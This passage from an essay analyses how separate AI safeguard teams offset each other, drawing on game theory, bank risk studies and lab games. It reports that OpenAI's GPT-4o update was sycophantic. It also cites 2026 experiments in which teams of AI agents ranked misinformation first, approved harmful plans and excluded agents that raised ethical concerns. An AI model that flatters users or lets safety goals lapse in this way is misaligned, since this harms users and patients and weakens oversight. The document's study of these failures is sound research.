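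At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings misled the operators. They had long handled small faults with informal workarounds that they didn't systematically report. Similarly, a product team at an AI company might exempt a few trusted customers from a filter without telling the filter's owner. The misleading instruments are a weaker parallel because the operators misunderstood a machine, not another team.

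The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest match. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing had given the software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. The US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee the safety analysis, but Boeing employees did much of that oversight on its behalf. A product team that accepts the safety team's figures for the safety team's filter is in a similar position to the regulator, although it should find it easier to ask a colleague for the underlying data.

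All three cases have a serious weakness as evidence about AI companies. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which investigators did because the cases ended in disaster. The selection leaves out organizations that faced the same pressures without an accident, so it can't show how often these pressures lead to failure. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that engineers can measure an eroded seal much more easily than a flaw in an AI model. AI companies also employ many people to study these dangers, to a greater extent than NASA and Boeing did at a comparable stage.

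Barkett and colleagues base their case for structural secrecy inside AI companies mainly on safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because a researcher who resigns over a decision may well have told the executives everything but lacked the authority to change it.

They also suggest telling learning from drift by what prompts a company to change its safety policies, which should be new discoveries about safety if it is learning and competitors' moves if it is drifting. But the test may not give a clear answer. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it cited both the ambiguity of its danger thresholds and the risk of stopping while rivals continued.

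Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* also raises a problem for the two-team model. It disputes the idea that organizations break rules because they have weighed the penalties and decided to accept them. People may not realize that they are taking a risk. If so, changing a team's incentives may do little. Suppose the product team believes that the safety layer stops 95% of harmful requests, when it really stops 60%. With *b* = 0.4, the product team sets its own layer at 0.02. Doubling the team's concern about harm raises that only to 0.04, while giving the team the correct figure raises it to 0.16.

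### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company has a warning it can't easily verify. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI came to release it.

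During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several *reward signals*, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

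Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each model before release. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

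OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the expert testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later said this was the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) similarly concluded that the biggest mistake was apparently to overrule the expert testers based on the automated tests and the A/B test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

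Structural secrecy fits one part of this story well, since researchers at OpenAI were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots but their work was not yet part of the release process. Structural secrecy doesn't explain why the testers' doubts had so little influence, because the decision-makers knew about them. The testers had only their impressions, which were weaker evidence than the Challenger engineers' records of damaged seals from earlier flights. Another sign had come in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which republished a New York Times investigation.

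Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with this promise, since that model's faults were also behavioral. But OpenAI's internal tests had found those faults, so the case doesn't show whether testers' impressions alone would now stop a launch.

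OpenAI's account is also limited as evidence about separate teams, because it uses "we" almost throughout and doesn't specify whether the expert testers and the people running the A/B test had different managers. It shows how a company weighed numbers against impressions, but not whether one team prevailed over another.

### When each team assumes the other will catch the problem

A team that feels sure about the other layer may not check how well it works. Suppose the safety team, with *a* = 0.8, assumes that the product layer stops half of harmful requests. Its best response is a catch rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The product team, with *b* = 0.4, assumes that the safety layer stops 90%, so it chooses 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Residual harm is then 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576, more than twice the 0.260 that would result if each team knew the other's setting. Even a team that knows the other layer's catch rate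 can overestimate the layers' combined protection, because both may miss the same requests.

In this case, each team believes that someone else has dealt with the problem, whereas a team that free rides knows that harm will get through and leaves the work to others anyway. Psychologists have long studied *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could also act. Two experiments in 2026 found something similar in groups of AI agents.

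#### Organizations compared with single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared single AI agents with organizations of agents running on the same model, using the same 12 tasks for both. In ten, the agents were consultants whose clients wanted something that could lead to misconduct, such as more profit from lending to poor households. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

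With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. AI graders scored the consultants' proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Single agents were more likely to refuse the work, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also gave single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

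One of the news recommenders shows how a shared goal can be lost when agents divide the work. One agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Neither could see the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

Having a colleague check the work didn't necessarily help. In another run, an agent asked for approval of a plan that maximized misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though it had developed a more balanced method itself. Among the consultants, some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored those agents and then stopped including them in emails.

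The researchers also built 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents and varied how many agents were told to ignore ethics, from none to all. Organizations with a smaller share of these agents scored higher on ethics and lower on business. In the most efficient organizations, either all of the agents or none of them were told to ignore ethics. An organization counted as most efficient if no other organization beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Adding just a few agents told to ignore ethics made an organization less ethical without a proportionate gain in business.

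This resembles the two-team model, in which teams with different priorities end up wasting effort. The resemblance is only loose, because a real product team cares about safety to some extent and hasn't been told to ignore it.

The results also depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a 0-to-1 scale) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for news. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, mostly showed no such gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

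#### A manager and eight coders

In November, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams do worse and what could help. The researchers used similar software tasks and five Claude models. A manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

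In the sepsis task, the software had to decide whether to treat each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, because catching that many cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

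Agents working alone tended to favor the patients. The team running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from a test of one agent, or even of the same team on another task.

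The researchers had another AI model read the agents' records for signs of diffusion of responsibility. It checked whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, noticed that the software was harming patients, and tried to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task, which was not statistically significant.

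The table shows how much several arrangements improved safety compared with the ordinary team, averaged across the models. For sepsis, the safety score is the percentage of cases caught. For news, it is the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain in points | Share of sepsis gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing | News: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
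| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, including other coders' work. Before dividing up the task, the manager wrote a safety document describing what the finished system had to achieve and gave it to everyone. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the system, but apparently made them more cautious in their own parts. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, although it still left a gap with some models on the news task.

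Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, making coders report concerns to the manager wasn't enough either. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also wasn't enough, and it worked less well than making one agent responsible.

#### What this says about human teams

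The experiments are much better evidence about AI agents than about people, though all five models came from one company. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they can be fairly confident that a safety lead caused the improvement. The 84% doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because they didn't assign the behaviors. The AI model that looked for those behaviors also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation.

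More safety also meant less business success, because the agents couldn't meet both goals. Software that treated every patient would have caught every case, at $4,000 each. The researchers used a single agent's balance between the goals as their target, but an executive might reasonably want a different one.

The agents also shared one goal and had no careers, budgets or rivalries to protect. The November experiment therefore can't show whether one human team would deliberately loosen its layer because another had tightened. It shows how a goal can get lost when a manager divides up the work, even if everyone wants to achieve it. Developers train these agents to follow instructions closely, so the agents may be more reluctant than a human engineer to fix a problem in someone else's code, though an engineer who fears annoying another team might be just as reluctant.

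For a company with separate safeguard teams, the closest equivalent of the best remedy would be to set a written target for how much harm may get past all the layers combined, and to have one person who tests the whole system and can change any layer. To check whether it needs such a person, the company could plant a harmless fault that appears only when the layers run together and see whether either team reports it.

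## How far the models have been tested

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how one of its teams changes its safeguard layer after another team has changed its own. Such a measurement would need both teams' settings before and after the change. Published work by developers and researchers includes tests of layers, accounts of particular launches and experiments with AI agents, but none of it contains those settings.

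The nearest substitutes for direct tests come from banks, where some staff take risks for profit and others try to limit those risks, and from laboratory games that students play for money. They are relevant to three predictions: that one team loosens its safeguards when another tightens its own, that a team may do less if it commits first, and that a team benefits from committing first.

### Whether people relax when someone else controls the risk

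Around the turn of the century, many US banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the bank. The banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) then rose sharply. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests two reasons. Risk officers favored derivatives because they wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and managers of trading desks policed their own risks less once the bank had appointed a specialist.

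The trading desks' behavior is the closest thing to offsetting that anyone seems to have described in a real organization. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because both explanations predict more derivatives. The mechanism may also differ from the one in the two-team model, where a product team relaxes only because the safety layer stops some harm. A trading manager might relax because a risk officer exists, even if the officer stops no harm.

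If offsetting were complete, banks with stronger risk controls would be no safer than others. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 banking groups that held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They built a yearly index of the strength of each bank's controls from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
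- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They measured danger by *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When the index was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much banks differ, tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, which would reduce the average to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time. Banks that had strong controls before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

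Taken at face value, this means that any offsetting was incomplete. But it is unclear what caused what. A bank that plans to take more risk may strengthen its controls first, which would make controls look less useful than they are. Or a cautious bank may both avoid risk and hire a powerful risk officer, which would make controls look more useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls over the following decade, and did not strengthen them faster than other banks. This fits the idea that some banks simply have a more cautious culture than others. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a frightened board cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded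 that such changes probably don't explain the whole result, though they call the two explanations very difficult to separate. Baugh, Ege and Yust found in *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance* that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their controls later took more risk, but the same doubt applies to that finding.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test. It required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them.

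Share prices became less volatile in both groups after the law passed, and the fall was at least as large among the banks that already complied. The new committees had no detectable effect, but looking only at the banks that had to change would have made the committees seem to reduce volatility. Banks that had to appoint a risk officer became riskier relative to the others, by about 23% of the typical level. But there were only four of them, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The result for committees also comes from a small sample, of 14 banks.

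The two studies can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli's index depends heavily on how senior and well paid the risk officer is, while a bank could satisfy the law with an officer or committee that nobody listens to. Both studies also found no significant effect of risk controls on the derivatives that banks held for trading, but neither recorded whether traders policed their own risks less. Share prices and derivatives holdings reflect only the net result, so a bank whose controls never worked looks the same as one whose controls worked but whose traders offset them.

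A July 2026 experiment is less informative than the bank studies, although it sounds closer to the subject. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so.

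That looks like the opposite of offsetting, since one player's carelessness made the other more careless. But the players were rivals who each bore only their own risk, so one player's caution didn't protect the other or give the other a reason to relax. The game also had no layers, no leader whose choice the other player saw before responding, and no employer with authority over both.

### Whether a leader leaves work to the follower

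In the two-team model, residual harm rises by two thirds when the safety team commits first, because the safety team then does less and leaves more to the product team. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's version of this prediction on 192 students in Nottingham.

The students played in pairs. Each had 17 tokens to divide between a private account, which paid 50 points per token, and a shared account, which paid both players but gave less for each additional token. One player in each pair, the high-value player, got more from the shared account than the other, the low-value player. If the other player contributed nothing, the high-value player would do best to contribute 15 tokens and the low-value player 6. Each token one player contributed lowered the other's best contribution by one, until it reached zero.

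Students kept the same role for 15 rounds but played with a randomly selected partner in each round. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round, so they had a reason to take every round seriously.

If both players choose at the same time, the high-value player should contribute 15 and the other nothing. If the high-value player goes first, that player should contribute nothing, knowing that the other will then contribute 6.

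| Who moves first | Predicted total | Actual total | High-value player's predicted earnings | High-value player's actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 | 1,289 |
| High-value player | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 | 1,203 |
| Low-value player | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 | 1,293 |

Contributions fell by 4.1 tokens when the high-value player led, less than half the 9 tokens that theory predicts. They stayed lower in the last five rounds, when everyone had experience.

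Leaders contributed more than predicted, and followers did not always do what was best for themselves. When the high-value player led, followers made their best response in 60% of games, contributed more than that in 31%, and less in 9%. When the low-value player led, followers made their best response in 25% of games, contributed more in 26%, and less in 49%. Gächter and colleagues interpret the low contributions as punishment, since 65% of them came after a leader had put in two tokens or fewer. Punishment became more common with experience, and generosity rarer.

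A product team that thinks the safety team is shirking might similarly refuse to make up for the missing work. Refusing hurt only the two players in the laboratory, but in a company it would also hurt the people the safeguards protect, so a team might be more reluctant to refuse.

The effect of going first also depends on how much the players differ. Gächter and colleagues ran another set of games in which the low-value player would contribute only 2 tokens if no one else contributed. Theory predicts a total of 15 tokens whoever goes first. The actual average was 14.3, and the order of play made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, the players valued the shared good almost equally, and the effect of timing had faded by the end. Gächter and colleagues conclude that having a leader reduces the total only if the players' interests differ enough,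 but not too much. Nobody knows where real safety and product teams fall in that range.

The experiment can't test the model's stranger prediction, that harm falls when the product team moves first and does nothing, because the experiment adds tokens together, whereas the model multiplies miss rates.

### Whether committing first is worth it

In theory, a high-value player in Nottingham who went first should have earned 190 points more than one who chose at the same time as their partner, but the player who went first actually earned 86 points less. In the games with a bigger difference between the players, both types earned most when they went second and least when they went first. Gächter and colleagues therefore doubt that the harmful order would arise if people could choose when to move, because nobody gains from it.

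Competing companies face a related decision. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each unit sells for $24 minus the total number of units they make. If they choose quantities at the same time, each makes 8 units and earns $64. If one firm commits first, its best choice is to make 12 units. The other firm then does best by making 6, so the leader earns $72 and the follower $36. Quantities are strategic substitutes, like two blocking layers, but here the leader gains by doing more because each firm wants the other to produce less.

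Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, ran laboratory markets with and without a leader. Some participants met a new partner each round and others kept the same one. In both groups, the firms produced more in total when one of them led, as theory predicts. But their individual choices differed considerably from the prediction. Followers often produced more than their best response to punish a leader who claimed a large share, and leaders would have earned more by claiming less. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute this to people disliking being worse off than their partner.

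This kind of punishment can be cheap. In the example above, a follower who makes 8 units instead of 6 gives up $4 and costs the leader $24.

Timing therefore changes people's behavior in roughly the predicted direction, but the leader gains less than predicted and sometimes loses. The Berlin experiment on imperfect observation was more encouraging because most leaders learned to commit. Its game had the same structure as the monitor example, so commitment may work better when one team flags misuse and another acts on the flags than when each team can block requests alone.

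Students playing alone may also behave differently from teams. *Who acts more like a game theorist?* (Müller and Tan, 2011) reports that in earlier experiments on games played once, groups came closer to the theoretical prediction than individuals did. If so, a product team might punish less than a student would. But behavior may change when players meet repeatedly, as teams in a company do. Müller and Tan therefore ran repeated markets as well as single ones.

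### Where the models' assumptions fail

In the two-team model, the teams play once, know each other's payoffs and always own the same layers. Few companies look like this, and each difference can change the results.

Cooperation is easier when teams deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two teams that both weigh harm at 0.4 agree to set their layers at 0.444, the joint optimum, which gives each a loss of 0.222. A team that breaks the agreement does best by loosening its layer to 0.222, which cuts its loss to 0.198 for one round. If the other team notices and stops cooperating for good, each team's loss rises to 0.245 in every later round.

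A team that cheats therefore gains 0.025 once and loses 0.023 in every later round. The agreement can hold if, in every round, each team thinks the chance of another round is above 52%. Huck, Müller and Normann found some cooperation of this kind among firms that chose at the same time, which competed less fiercely when they kept the same partner. In a company, frequent reorganizations would make such cooperation harder, and so would settings that the other team can't see.

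Shared pay also brings the teams' settings closer together. Suppose the safety team weighs harm at 0.8 and the product team at 0.4, as before, but half of each team's bonus now depends on the company's loss. The safety team already weighs harm as the company does, so its best response stays the same. The product team now acts as if it weighed harm at 0.6. The safety team's setting falls from 0.706 to 0.615, and the product team's rises from 0.118 to 0.231. The company's loss falls from 0.464 to 0.453, more than halfway to the optimum of 0.444. But residual harm rises from 0.260 to 0.296, because the product team's stricter setting doesn't fully offset the safety team's looser one.

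A third team can have a similar effect. Suppose the company adds an enforcement team that has its own blocking layer and also weighs harm at 0.4. The three teams then settle at 0.591 for the safety layer and 0.141 for each of the others. Residual harm rises to 0.302 despite the extra layer, but the company's loss still falls, to 0.436, because the burden of strictness is spread more evenly.

Teams can also misjudge each other's priorities. If a safety team sets its layer first and believes that the product team weighs harm at 0.4, it will hold its own layer to 0.444 to make the product team do more. If the true weight is 0.1, the product team responds with only 0.056, and residual harm is 0.525. Had the safety team known the true weight, it would have chosen 0.762, and residual harm would have been 0.232.

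Ownership of safeguards also changes. OpenAI has moved its preparedness work between teams several times, and Anthropic's Safeguards team shares work on refusal training with other teams. If the product layer passed to a team that weighed harm at 0.8, its best setting would roughly double, from 0.118 to 0.235, even if the safety team changed nothing. An outsider who saw only the settings could easily mistake the effect of the new owner for a response to the other layer.

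### How a company could measure offsetting

A company could measure offsetting from records it probably already has. It would need a log of every change to thresholds, rules and system prompts, with the date and the team responsible. It could then check how much one team changed its layer after another team tightened its own.

Thresholds are a poor measure of strictness because a threshold of 0.7 means different things on different classifiers, and retraining changes what it means on the same one. The company should instead run a fixed set of harmful and legitimate requests through the old and new versions of each layer. The share of harmful requests that each version blocks gives *s* and *p* on a common scale. This can show how far the settings moved, but not how safe the product is today, because a fixed set will miss new kinds of attack.

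Shared causes are harder to rule out. Suppose a new model comes out in the same week that the safety team tightens its cybersecurity filter from 0.5 to 0.6, and the product team then lowers its cybersecurity layer from 0.30 to 0.24. The product team may be offsetting the tighter filter, or it may have loosened all its layers because the new model refuses more by itself.

The company can separate the effect of the release from that of the tightening by looking at a subject where the safety team changed nothing, such as fraud. If the product layer for fraud dropped from 0.30 to 0.28, the release probably accounts for 0.02 of the fall for cybersecurity as well. The remaining 0.04 is the estimated response to the tightening, or 0.4 for each unit of extra strictness. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues used it on banks.

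In the two-team model, the ratio of 0.4 is also the product team's weight on harm, *b*, but the company can use the ratio without the model. Ignoring the release and assuming the layers are independent, residual harm would have fallen from 0.350 to 0.280 if the product team had done nothing. With the team's response, residual harm falls only to 0.296, so offsetting cancelled about 23% of the improvement. The company could avoid assuming independence by running the same requests through both layers together.

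The comparison works only if the two subjects would otherwise have moved alike. The company can check whether they did so in earlier months, but some problems would remain:

- A new model may be much better at hacking than at fraud, so its release would affect the two subjects differently.
- A newly discovered attack may lead both teams to tighten at once, which would hide any offsetting.
- If all subjects share one budget for false refusals, the product team may loosen its fraud layer to make room for the stricter cybersecurity filter. The estimate would then be too small.
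- Both changes may belong to one agreed plan to move blocking from one layer to the other, which is coordination and not offsetting.

An experiment would avoid most of this. The safety team could draw lots to decide the order in which it tightens its filter for several low-risk subjects, such as spam and profanity. Model releases would then have no systematic connection with the order. The safety team could also tell the product team about half of the changes at once and about the rest a month later. If the product layer moves only after the product team hears of a change, a shared cause is unlikely. (The product team might notice anyway from its refusal figures, so the company should ask it.)

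The timing of measurements matters because a product team may loosen its own layer in advance if it expects a stricter filter, or take months to respond if it is busy with other work. Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance for a similar reason. A company could leave out the weeks between announcing a change and making it, then follow both layers for several months.

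| Data needed | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Dated log of changes, with owners and reasons | Finding each tightening and setting aside jointly planned ones |
| Old versions of every layer | Testing earlier settings on the same requests |
| Fixed set of harmful and legitimate requests | Measuring strictness and joint misses |
| Dates of releases, new attacks and reorganizations | Separating shared causes from responses |
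| Record of who knew about each change, and when | Telling a response from a coincidence |
| Refusals and complaints by subject | Checking whether a shared budget forced the response |

The company would also need enough changes to study. Four banks were too few for researchers to learn much about risk officers, and a handful of filter updates would also be too few. Several developers could give their logs to one outside researcher, who could publish the combined estimate without revealing any company's settings.

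### Why public cases are a poor substitute

Outsiders hear about safeguards mostly when something goes wrong, when an employee leaves in protest, or when a company wants credit for caution. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update after users complained, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra made the company look careful. Hardly anyone writes about the hundreds of routine adjustments to safeguards.

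Publicly known incidents can exaggerate how often product teams offset a safety team's changes. In an invented example, safety teams tighten their layers 1,000 times and product teams offset 200 of those changes. A visible incident follows 10% of the offset changes and 2% of the others. The public then learns of 20 incidents that involved offsetting and 16 that did not. Offsetting appears in 56% of the known cases, although product teams offset only 20% of the changes.

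The bias can also run the other way. If a product team loosens a filter, the extra harm may never become public, while a launch that executives stop for safety reasons may well get a press release. Collecting more public cases can't correct for this unless we know how many cases of each kind are missing. A company could avoid the problem by choosing a period in advance, such as the next six months, and publishing the result of every change its teams make in that time.
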